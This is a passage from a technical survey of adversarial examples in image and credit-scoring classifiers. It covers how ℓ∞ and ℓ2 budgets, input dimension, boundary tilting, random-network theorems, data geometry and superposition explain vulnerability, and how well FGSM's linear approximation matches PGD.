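where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds t. The average margin is w·μ, and the attack subtracts ε‖w‖₁ from it. Here Σ describes variation within a class. The covariance of the whole dataset would also include the gap between the classes, and so would overstate the spread.

Dan and colleagues use the formula to compare two datasets that are equally easy to classify without an attacker. In both, the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, the best score has an average margin of 6 standard deviations, and about one input in a billion is misclassified. The first dataset spreads the signal evenly across all d coordinates, 6/√d each, while the second has all of it in one coordinate. An attacker with ε = 6/√d shifts the best score for the first dataset by 6 standard deviations, which cancels the margin and raises the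 error rate to 50%. No other classifier does better on that dataset. For the second, the same attacker shifts the best score by 6/√d, or 0.11 standard deviations at d = 3,072, and the error rate rises to about two in a billion.

Tsipras and colleagues give a similar example in which the score is the average of d features. Each feature has standard deviation 1 and a mean of η or −η, depending on the class. With η = 3/√d, the average has a margin of 3 standard deviations and classifies more than 99% of inputs correctly. An attacker who can shift every feature by ε = 2η changes the margin to −3, and accuracy falls below 1%. At d = 3,072 this shift is 0.108, about a ninth of a feature's standard deviation. Each feature alone gives the right answer only about 52% of the time, so a small shift is enough to make it favor the wrong class on average.

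The data also include one strong feature, which takes the values 1 and −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A classifier that uses only this feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. A classifier that exceeds 99% accuracy on clean inputs must rely on the weak features, and its accuracy under attack is at most 19%. This limit applies to nonlinear classifiers too, because the attacker can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class.

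In other datasets, the vulnerability comes from using a linear score. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) describes inputs with n coordinates whose sum is close to 0.01n for one class and −0.01n for the other. An attacker with ε = ½ can move the sum by n/2, fifty times the margin, although random noise of a similar size leaves the classifier accurate. Every linear classifier is vulnerable on this data. A classifier that rounds each coordinate before adding them up resists the attack, because rounding removes the small changes.

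### How much is due to the ℓ∞ norm

For the same ε, the strongest ℓ2 perturbation moves a linear score by only ε‖w‖₂. Changing every coordinate by ε with random signs typically moves the score by about the same amount. Using the same ε for both norms favours ℓ∞, because the corners of the ℓ∞ cube have Euclidean length ε√d.

The effects of random changes also largely cancel under ℓ2. In high dimension d, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the weight vector w, so a random perturbation of Euclidean length ε typically moves the score by about ε‖w‖₂/√d. A perturbation of the same length along w moves it about √d times as far, as Fawzi and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. Unlike the gain under ℓ∞, this factor is the same for every w, including one with a single nonzero weight.

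An attacker can succeed with only partial control of the input. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied attacks restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace. For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation in the subspace that changes the label is about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest in the full d-dimensional space. If m is 1% of d, it is about ten times as long, which may still be too small to see.

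A fairer comparison gives both norms perturbations of similar Euclidean length. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), which attacks image networks used as models of the brain, pairs an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 with an ℓ2 budget of 5. On 224 × 224 colour images, that ℓ∞ budget allows a Euclidean length of up to about 4.6.

*Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, which is a cube, with an ℓ2 ball of equal volume. For large d, the ℓ2 ball has a radius of about 0.48ε√d. The share of the cube inside this ball tends to zero as d grows, because a coordinate drawn uniformly from −ε to ε has a mean square of ε²/3. Most points in the cube therefore have an ℓ2 length close to 0.58ε√d and lie outside the ball.

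For the score with Gaussian weights, ‖w‖₂ = 1 and d = 3,072, these choices give quite different results.

| Permitted set | Longest δ in ℓ2 | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 ball, ε = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ℓ2 ball with the same volume as the cube | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| ℓ∞ cube, ε = 8/255 | 1.74 | 1.39 |
| ℓ2 ball that just contains the cube | 1.74 | 1.74 |

At the CIFAR-10 budgets of Croce and colleagues, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, the ℓ∞ attack moves the score 2.8 times as far as the ℓ2 attack. If the ℓ2 attacker may use perturbations as long as those at the corners of the ℓ∞ cube, the ℓ2 attack is stronger. Much of the ℓ∞ attack's apparent strength therefore comes from its larger set of allowed perturbations.

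The last row is a case of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' rule for matching budgets, ε_p = ε∞ d^(1/p). If all the weights have a magnitude close to m, then ‖w‖_q is about m d^(1/q), and the largest shift under any ℓp norm is

ε_p ‖w‖_q ≈ ε∞ d^(1/p) · m d^(1/q) = ε∞ m d,

since 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm has dropped out of the result. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found support for the rule when they trained CIFAR-10 networks against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with a range of budgets. Plotted against the rescaled budget, the two sets of vulnerability curves almost coincided.

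Uneven weights make some difference, especially under ℓ1, where the attacker uses only the largest weight. Franceschi and colleagues' results imply an extra factor of about √(2 ln d) for a random w, or about 4 at d = 3,072. An attacker can't get the full gain on images, because the matched ℓ1 budget is 96 and no pixel value can change by more than 1, so using the whole budget means changing at least 96 values.

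### Credit scores with tens of features

A lender's model may have only a few dozen inputs, such as income, debts and past repayments. With 30 equal weights, choosing the sign of each change moves the score √30, or about 5.5, times as far as random signs typically would. The factor is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network that predicts loan defaults. Baviskar standardised the numeric features, so a budget of ε = 0.05 lets each one change by up to 5% of its standard deviation. The attacks were FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats smaller gradient steps within the same budget, here ten steps of 0.01. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who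 repays. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| | AUROC | Accuracy | Expected portfolio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.735 | 81.3% | 15,071 |
| FGSM | 0.658 | 75.6% | 15,833 |
| PGD | 0.658 | 74.3% | 15,841 |

The losses are in notional units, and PGD raises them by about 5%.

We can roughly estimate the shift-to-spread ratio from these results by assuming that the scores of defaulters and other borrowers follow Gaussian curves with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.735 means that the two averages are 0.89 standard deviations apart, and an AUROC of 0.658 means that they are 0.57 apart. The attack moves both groups towards each other, so each has shifted by half the difference, or about 0.16 standard deviations. Ten independent features with equal weights would give the same shift at this budget, since 0.05 × √10 ≈ 0.16. With 3,072 such features, the shift would be 2.8 standard deviations.

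If the score were linear, the shift would be proportional to ε, which lets us predict the AUROC at the other budgets Baviskar tried. At ε = 0.01 the prediction is 0.72, and Baviskar reports about 0.71. At ε = 0.10 the prediction is 0.57, and the reported value is about 0.56. The agreement is good, but this is only a consistency check because Baviskar labels the reported figures illustrative and names neither the dataset nor the number of features.

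This small shift removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing because the model's margins were already small. The attack is also stronger than most real ones, since it makes reliable borrowers look risky and defaulters look safe. If only the defaulters manipulated their data, the same calculation would give an AUROC of about 0.70.

Real applicants can't change most of their records, so the largest shift in the score is ε times the sum of |wᵢ| over the features they can change. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested this restriction on nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an online lender, with 28 original features. In preliminary runs that allowed changes to every feature, PGD with ε = 0.1 lowered AUROC to 0.74. When they limited the gradient attacks to features an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as annual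 income and debt-to-income ratio, the AUROC of a logistic regression fell only from 0.904 to 0.862. FGSM and PGD gave the same figure, as they should for a linear score.

Niewzwaag and colleagues' budget isn't comparable with Baviskar's, because they scaled each continuous feature by its full range rather than its standard deviation. The raw data include an annual income of $8.7 million, while the standard deviation of income is about $62,000. The researchers removed implausible values before scaling, but for a feature with such a long tail, a tenth of the remaining range could still be several standard deviations.

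## Whether vulnerability grows with input dimension

An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many coordinates as a CIFAR-10 image. If extra coordinates gave the attacker more power, classifiers would become easier to fool as the resolution of their inputs rose. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that they do, starting from three premises about a linear score with n coordinates:

1. The budget ε doesn't depend on n. An 8-bit image file has the same 256 levels at any resolution.
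2. The average weight magnitude m doesn't depend on n.
3. The score is linear in the coordinates.

The largest shift is then εmn, which grows in proportion to n. They called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message in a picture. A linear score responds only to the pattern that lines up with its weights, even when the picture contains much stronger patterns. They extended the argument to deep networks by hypothesising that these are nearly linear too. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Designers choose such components because they make training easier.

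An attack succeeds when the shift exceeds the margin, so a growing shift makes a classifier more vulnerable only if the margin grows more slowly. The conclusion needs this fourth premise, which Goodfellow and colleagues left unstated.

### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin (2016) rejected that premise in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. They argued that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as n grows, the clean score w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the change an attacker can make to the score does not grow relative to it.

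They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation, adding a little random noise to both versions. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose boundary is placed as far as possible from both classes. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Raising the error rate to 99% took a perturbation of ℓ2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was nearly the same, 0.164 and 0.155, although the large images had 51 times as many pixels.

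Enlarging an image need not make a linear model more vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack. Suppose we replace each pixel with k copies. If the original pixel had weight wᵢ, giving each copy weight wᵢ/k produces the same score. The sum of the weight magnitudes is unchanged, so an ℓ∞ attack of the same size shifts the new score exactly as far as the old one. An SVM favors these equal weights because they have the smallest ℓ2 norm of all the weights that produce the same scores.

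Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs has no adversarial examples. In each 100 × 100 image, the left half is random noise and the right half is entirely black or white, depending on the class. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave almost no weight to the left half and equal weight to every pixel on the right. An attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would then also hesitate between the classes. This refutes Goodfellow and colleagues' statement that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker claim that it can cause them.

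Whether vulnerability grows depends on what the new coordinates contribute. The table shows how each quantity grows with n when the score weights all n coordinates equally and m is fixed.

| New coordinates | Largest ℓ∞ shift | Average margin | Spread of the score | ε that cancels the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of existing ones | n | n | n | constant |
| Independent, each as informative as the old ones | n | n | √n | constant |
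| Independent, with a fixed total of evidence divided among them | n | √n | √n | falls as 1/√n |

In the second row, the classifier also becomes more accurate on clean inputs as n grows. In the other two rows, its accuracy stays the same because the margin remains a fixed number of standard deviations. Whether vulnerability grows in those rows therefore depends on the shift-to-spread ratio. This ratio is constant for copies, as Tanay and Griffin found, and grows as √n when the evidence is spread more thinly, as in the examples of Dan and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues. Real photographs probably fall between these cases, since a higher resolution adds some new detail and many near-copies.

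### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation doesn't depend on dimension. Images vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. A classifier's decision boundary can tilt far in a direction where images vary little, and the classifier will still give nearly the same answers on real images. But the boundary then lies close to those images, so an attacker can cross it with a small step in that direction.

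They measured the lean against the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer average image. The weight vector of that classifier is the difference between the two averages, and the tilt angle θ is the angle between this vector and the weights of the classifier under study. A later web article by Tanay and Griffin, *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, gives the average distance from the images to the boundary, for classes of equal size, as

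½ × (distance between the two class averages) × cos θ.

Suppose the variance of the data is 1 across the original boundary and one millionth in the direction of the tilt. By Tanay and Griffin's formula, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs. Over the same range, cos θ falls from 0.99 to 0.16, so the average distance to the boundary shrinks to about a sixth of what it was. The tilt reduces the spread of the score without changing the length of w, so the shift-to-spread ratio rises. The web article demonstrates that this can happen in images with only two coordinates.

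Overfitting can cause such a tilt. In the black-and-white problem, Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. An SVM with regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, misclassified 2.2% of the training images and tilted by about 3°. Without regularisation, the SVM fitted every training image, including the noise, and tilted by 87°. It could then be fooled by faint, fine-grained perturbations that looked like those that fool deep networks. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°, and test error was lowest at an intermediate tilt.

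Fooling an SVM whose boundary has little tilt requires a different kind of perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues found their 3-versus-7 pattern hard to interpret, but Tanay and Griffin pointed out that it resembles the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, and that the changes it makes to an image are easy to see.

The most extreme case came from a common preprocessing step that rescales the data to have equal variance in every direction. After this step, the SVM still had a test error of only 1.5%, but changes of length about 10⁻¹⁸ could alter its labels. Random changes could also alter them.

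All this evidence concerns linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesized that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks in the same way. They also found that penalizing large weights stops helping once the penalty acts on rescaled features instead of pixels. Tilting doesn't rule out a role for dimension, because larger images can have more directions in which the data vary little.

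### Attacks that leave the true label unchanged

In the black-and-white problem, the only way to fool the classifier is to change what the picture shows. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) formally distinguishes such changes from attacks that fool the model without changing the true label. It assumes that a second linear score, with weights w⋆, determines the true label. An attack is *consistent* if it changes the model's label but leaves the true score unchanged, which requires w⋆·δ = 0.

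Under this condition, subtracting any multiple of w⋆ from w leaves w·δ unchanged. Hölder's inequality therefore limits |w·δ| to ε‖w − νw⋆‖_q for every number ν, and the attacker can reach the smallest of these limits. A consistent attack with an ℓp budget of ε exists if and only if

ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw⋆‖_q ≥ |w·x|.

The minimum is the distance, in the dual norm, from w to the line of multiples of w⋆. Suppose w = (3, −1, 0.5), ε = 0.1, and the true label depends only on the first coordinate. A consistent ℓ∞ attack can't change that coordinate, so the largest shift in the score falls from 0.45 to 0.15, and an input with a margin of 0.36 is safe from it. In the black-and-white problem, w is almost exactly a multiple of the true weights, so a consistent attack can barely change the score. Tilting the boundary moves w away from that line and makes consistent attacks possible.

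For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, a consistent attack exists with probability 2Φ(r) − 1. Φ(r) is the probability that a standard Gaussian is below r, and r is the shift-to-spread ratio with ‖w‖_q replaced by the minimum above.

Dimension matters again in this formula. Suppose the pixels are independent with a standard deviation of 0.25, and w has a correlation of 0.99 with the true weights and otherwise differs from them at random. With ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞, r is about 0.78 at d = 3,072, where consistent attacks exist for 57% of inputs, and about 5.5 at d = 150,528, where they exist for practically all inputs. Vilucchio and colleagues show that, for such weights, the probability that a consistent attack exists tends to 1 as d grows, unless w matches the true weights perfectly.

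Real pixels aren't independent, and models with few nonzero weights can behave differently. The definition also excludes the many attacks that change the true score a little without changing the true label, so it gives a lower bound on the vulnerability that matters.

### Weights that shrink as 1/√d

Goodfellow and colleagues' second premise, a fixed average weight, does not hold for neural networks. Before training, engineers usually set the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to each neuron, because signals would otherwise grow or fade from layer to layer. For a neuron that takes in d pixels, a typical weight is then about 1/√d, so the attacker can shift the score by about d × ε/√d = ε√d. The clean score stays about the same size at every d, so vulnerability grows as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made this correction to the original argument.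 Vulnerability would stay constant only if the average derivative shrank as 1/d, as the weights do for copied pixels.

They proved the same result for deep ReLU networks under five assumptions:

- Each ReLU blocks half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The neurons form layers, and no path through the network passes through the same layer twice.
- Every weight has mean zero and a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to its neuron.
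- Weights in different layers are independent.
- Different weights of the same neuron are uncorrelated.

The derivative of a logit with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from that pixel to the logit, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Wider layers add paths but have smaller weights, and the two effects cancel. The ℓ2 norm of the logit's gradient therefore doesn't depend on d or how the layers are arranged.

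A further assumption is that every pixel has the same pattern of connections to the output. This is exactly true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position. Under this assumption, the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, so each derivative is about 1/√d and its ℓ1 norm grows as √d. With matched budgets, the first-order damage grows as √d under every ℓp norm.

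The theorem doesn't cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. Its assumptions about the weights hold by design before training but not afterwards, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested whether the trend holds after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per edge by copying pixels. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters, then attacked them using PGD with ε = 0.08% of the pixel range, or a fifth of one brightness level. Accuracy on unattacked images didn't depend on image size. The average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability rose with it.

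Enlarging an image by copying its pixels adds no information, so the images themselves can't explain why vulnerability grew with size. A network that averaged each block of copies and classified the resulting small image would be equally vulnerable to an ℓ∞ attack at every image size, but ordinary training didn't produce such a network.

The random starting weights may be the reason. Suppose every neuron in the first layer has a separate weight for each pixel. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the pixel's value, so the copies of a pixel always receive equal updates, and any random differences between their weights remain after training. These differences don't affect clean images, but an attacker can exploit them by raising some copies and lowering others. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, the boundary tilts in directions in which the data don't vary at all. The penalty in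 an SVM removes the differences, which would explain why the enlarged digits showed no such trend. The argument applies only loosely to convolutional networks, because they share weights between positions.

Strong regularisation also removed the trend in the CIFAR-10 test. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. As they raised the attack budget used in training, vulnerability depended less on image size until the dependence disappeared, and accuracy on unaltered images began to fall only near that point. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was the same at all four sizes, as if the networks first shrank the images back to 32 × 32.

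In a further test with about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, vulnerability depended on dimension in much the same way. But adversarial training gave a better trade-off on the full 256 × 256 photographs than on smaller versions of them, so shrinking isn't the best strategy for real high-resolution images.

Gradients were larger on test images than on training images, and this gap also grew in proportion to √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training data, networks tend to return to the gradients they had before training.

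### Random networks

Several theorems show that random networks are vulnerable whatever the data look like. These networks have Gaussian weights and a single output, whose sign is the label. If an image's coordinates have magnitude about 1, its length ‖x‖₂ is about √d. For a single neuron with weights of variance 1/d, the output and the length of the gradient are both about 1, so a step of length about 1 up or down the gradient, as needed, is enough to flip the sign. This step is about 1/√d of the image's length, or 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.26% for an ImageNet photograph.

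Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved this, up to logarithmic factors, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For any fixed input x, following the gradient in very small steps flips the sign of the output with a probability that tends to 1 as d grows. The proof shows that the gradient's length stays above a positive constant throughout a ball around x. The output starts small, so it reaches zero before the path leaves the ball.

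Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, extended the result to two-layer networks with more neurons than inputs and proved that one gradient step is enough to find an adversarial example. At distances much smaller than √d, the gradient hardly changes, so the network is nearly linear on the scale of the attack. They regard this as a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis. For ReLU networks, a fixed direction that doesn't depend on the input works as well as the gradient.

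*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) covers networks with any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. Its bound on perturbation size grows exponentially with depth. The paper also shows that sufficiently deep random networks compute nearly constant functions, whose sign no small perturbation can flip, so some limit on depth is necessary.

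These theorems concern ℓ2 perturbations and untrained weights. An untrained network's output is unrelated to what the picture shows, so flipping its sign isn't a meaningful mistake. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled the images to a length of 28 and, for most of 1,000 digits, found a perturbation a few units long that changed the network's answer. They used only one image size, so the experiment doesn't test whether vulnerability grows with dimension.

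Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, give results for every ℓp norm. The ℓp Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the ℓp size of the change in the input that caused it. For sufficiently wide random networks with L hidden layers and no constant terms, they prove that with high probability it equals, up to a bounded factor,

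d^(1−1/p) · √(ln(eL)) for p ≥ 2,

where e ≈ 2.718. The constant is therefore proportional to d under ℓ∞ and to √d under ℓ2. The growth under ℓ∞ looks faster than Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √d, but the difference comes from the scale of the weights. Dirksen and colleagues use larger weights in the last layer, so the clean score is itself about √d for an image with coordinates of about 1. Relative to the clean score, the ℓ∞ constant again grows as √d. Depth has little effect in this formula, which rises only 2.4-fold between one hidden layer and 100.

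For p below 2, the Lipschitz constant is about √(d·ln(eL)). Under ℓ1, this is far more than an attacker gains at a typical input, where the largest derivative is only about √(2 ln d). Some inputs must therefore have a gradient much more concentrated on one coordinate. The Lipschitz constant describes the worst input, which can be unlike a real image.

### Explanations based on the geometry of data

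In another group of theorems, adversarial examples result from the data, so no classifier can avoid them. These theorems use *concentration of measure*. For example, if a region fills at least half of a cube with sides of length 1, in any number of dimensions, then all but at most 4.3% of the cube lies within a Euclidean distance of 1 from that region, and all but at most 0.0004% within 2. The diagonal of a d-dimensional cube is √d, so these distances are tiny by comparison when d is large. A distance of 1 corresponds to a typical change of 4.6/255 per coordinate in a CIFAR-10 image and 0.7/255 in an ImageNet photograph.

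If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube to some class, the other classes together fill at least half, so almost every point of the cube is a short step from a different label. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, restate a theorem of this kind by Shafahi and colleagues. An image from the class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

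1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1 and the probability would exceed 99% at ε = 1.

Real images don't fill the cube evenly. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that neighbouring pixels become more strongly correlated as resolution rises, which makes the distribution more peaked. They also note that higher resolution should intuitively make classification easier, and conclude that the classifiers are probably at fault. Daniely and Schacham add that people perform these tasks without suffering from adversarial examples, so the interesting cases are those where a robust classifier exists.

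Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how little of the cube real classes occupy. They enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average side of the box (the geometric mean) was 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels and 0.054 at 96 × 96. The volume of the box is this average raised to the power d, so each class fills a tiny fraction of the cube and U is very large. At 32 × 32, the theorem gives a useful bound only for perturbations that change pixels by about half their range. These figures are rough because the researchers had to generate 100 variants of each photograph for the calculation.

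Pal and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper reviews, proved that adversarial examples are avoidable only if some class occupies an exponentially small volume. A small volume doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because the classes must also lie far enough apart, which is very hard to check for real images.

### Photographs at four resolutions

Because theory was inconclusive, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets: vegetable seeds in 15 classes (VegSeed), dishes in 30 classes (Food-30), and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB). They shrank high-resolution originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per edge, so that each resolution showed the same scenes.

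The experiment used four architectures at every resolution: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50 and a classifier on top of CLIP, a large pretrained image encoder. Each was trained in four versions, for 192 networks in total: undefended, with JPEG compression of the input, with denoising, and with adversarial training. A gradient attack searched for the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that changed each image's predicted label. The table shows the root-mean-square change per coordinate, in brightness levels, enough to fool the most robust model on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

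| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 3.9-fold |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.4-fold |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.45 | 4.8-fold |

If vulnerability grew as √d, the 39-fold increase in coordinates between these sizes would mean a 6.2-fold reduction. The most robust models became more vulnerable as resolution increased, but more slowly than √d. Results for undefended models varied more. On Food-30 and ResynthDB, the reduction ranged from 2.6-fold for the CLIP classifier on Food-30 to 11-fold for ResNet-50 on ResynthDB.

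CLIP's preprocessing resizes every picture to 224 × 224, so the network's input had the same dimension throughout. The change needed to fool the undefended CLIP classifier still fell 2.6-fold on Food-30 and 5-fold on ResynthDB, so a larger network input can't explain the drop. The likely causes are the attacker's finer control over a sharper picture and differences in the detail that the classifier learned to use.

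Forcing a particular wrong label was only slightly harder than causing any error. It took 2.2 to 3.9 times the mean squared change on average, and the absolute difference shrank as resolution rose.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry and the distribution of real images, or from the architecture of neural networks. The CIFAR-10 enlargement test suggests that networks are at least partly responsible, since vulnerability grew even though copying pixels added no detail to the images. The test doesn't show how much real detail contributes.

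### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different cause within the network, superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so changing one feature also slightly changes the values the network computes for others.

An attacker can add up these small effects just as a pixel attack adds up small weights. Suppose a layer with 100 dimensions represents 1,000 features in random directions. The overlap between two directions is typically about 0.08. An attacker who can change every feature by ε, choosing the sign of each change to increase the total, shifts the reading of one feature by about 81ε, compared with ε if the directions were perpendicular. On this account, vulnerability depends on how many features share a layer, which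 needn't increase with the number of pixels.

In small artificial models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed superposition. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. That leaves open whether superposition causes the vulnerability of full-sized networks or merely changes along with it.

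## How far the linear approximation holds

The dual-norm estimate of the rise in a network's loss, ε‖g‖₁, uses only the gradient at x, but the gradient changes as the attacker moves away from x. If it changes little within the budget, the estimate is good and FGSM finds nearly the best perturbation. If it changes a lot, the estimate can be badly wrong and FGSM's perturbation can be far from the best.

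### The error for a smooth loss

Suppose the loss L has second derivatives. They form a matrix H, the Hessian, and the curvature of the loss along a unit vector v is vᵀHv. Suppose also that the magnitude of this curvature is at most K in every direction and at every point of the ε-ball. On the straight line from x to x + δ, the second derivative of the loss is δᵀHδ, which is at most K‖δ‖₂² in magnitude. Integrating twice gives a bound on the error of linearisation:

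|L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ| ≤ ½K‖δ‖₂².

The bound depends on the ℓ2 length of δ even when the budget is set in ℓ∞. At a corner of the ℓ∞ cube, ‖δ‖₂² = ε²d, so the bound is ½Kε²d. With ε = 8/255, ε²d is 3.0 for a CIFAR-10 image and 148 for an ImageNet photograph.

The error bound grows as d, while the first-order gain grows only as √d if the gradient keeps the same ℓ2 length and spreads over all the coordinates. The ratio of the error bound to the gain therefore grows as ε√d. The ℓ∞ attack is strong because the cube's corners are far from its center, but that distance also makes the linear estimate less reliable.

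The actual error can be much smaller than the bound. For a linear score with a logistic loss, H is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, where p is the probability of the correct class, so all the curvature lies along w. At a random corner, the second-order term averages ½ε²p(1 − p)‖w‖₂², which is 1/d of the bound computed from the curvature at x. At the FGSM corner, ‖w‖₁² replaces ‖w‖₂², and for Gaussian weights the term reaches 64% of that bound. FGSM therefore moves in a direction where the loss is unusually curved, and this seems to be true of networks too. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens et al., 2019) cites earlier measurements in which the curvature was highest along the gradient.

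### Networks with linear pieces

The bound doesn't apply to ReLU networks, which have kinks where the second derivative doesn't exist. Each ReLU is either on or off. In any region of input space where none of them switches, every logit is an exactly linear function of the input. The gradient of the logit is constant inside such a piece and jumps at its border. A formula that needs only the gradient replaces the bound:

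L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ = ∫₀¹ (∇L(x + tδ) − g)·δ dt.

The error of the linear approximation is the dot product of the perturbation δ with the average change in the gradient along the line from x to x + δ. If the ℓ∞ norm of δ is at most ε, Hölder's inequality limits the size of the error to ε times the average ℓ1 norm of that change.

A single kink can make FGSM fail. Suppose an attacker wants to raise a score that depends on one coordinate, and a change of δ in that coordinate changes the score by δ − 4·max(δ − 0.05, 0). The slope is 1 up to δ = 0.05 and −3 after that. With ε = 0.1, the linear estimate is a gain of 0.1, but the full step lowers the score by 0.1, while half the step would raise it by 0.05.

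In practice, a perturbation's ℓ2 length matters for ReLU networks much as it does for smooth losses. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) took FGSM perturbations and random corners of the ℓ∞ ball at ε = 8/255 and zeroed different fractions of their coordinates, which shortens them in ℓ2 without changing their ℓ∞ size. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the linearisation error depended strongly on the ℓ2 length and was much higher for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

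### How well one gradient predicts the damage

FGSM's success on deep networks was the original evidence that they are nearly linear. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network on MNIST with ε = 0.25, and it had an error rate of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%. They had preprocessed the CIFAR-10 images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this ε was about a fifth of a standard deviation and isn't directly comparable with values such as 8/255.

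These results show that the initial gradient points in a harmful direction. They don't show that the loss rose by the amount the linear approximation predicts, because the model's label can change even if the rise was smaller or larger than that.

A more informative comparison is between FGSM and PGD, which recomputes the gradient after each small step. Mądry and colleagues attacked two networks they had trained on PGD examples.

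| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 45.8% | 89.3% |

One gradient step caused three quarters of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only a third on MNIST, where the perturbation budget is much larger. Both networks had adversarial training, which tends to make the loss function more linear, so these shares may be different for networks trained without it.

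To test the first-order account, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks of one architecture with different kinds and strengths of regularisation. They then measured each network's average gradient norm and its vulnerability to PGD, an iterated attack. Plotted against each other, the two measurements fell close to a single curve whatever the training method, so a network's gradient norm almost completely predicted its vulnerability. They concluded that large gradients are the main cause of adversarial examples.

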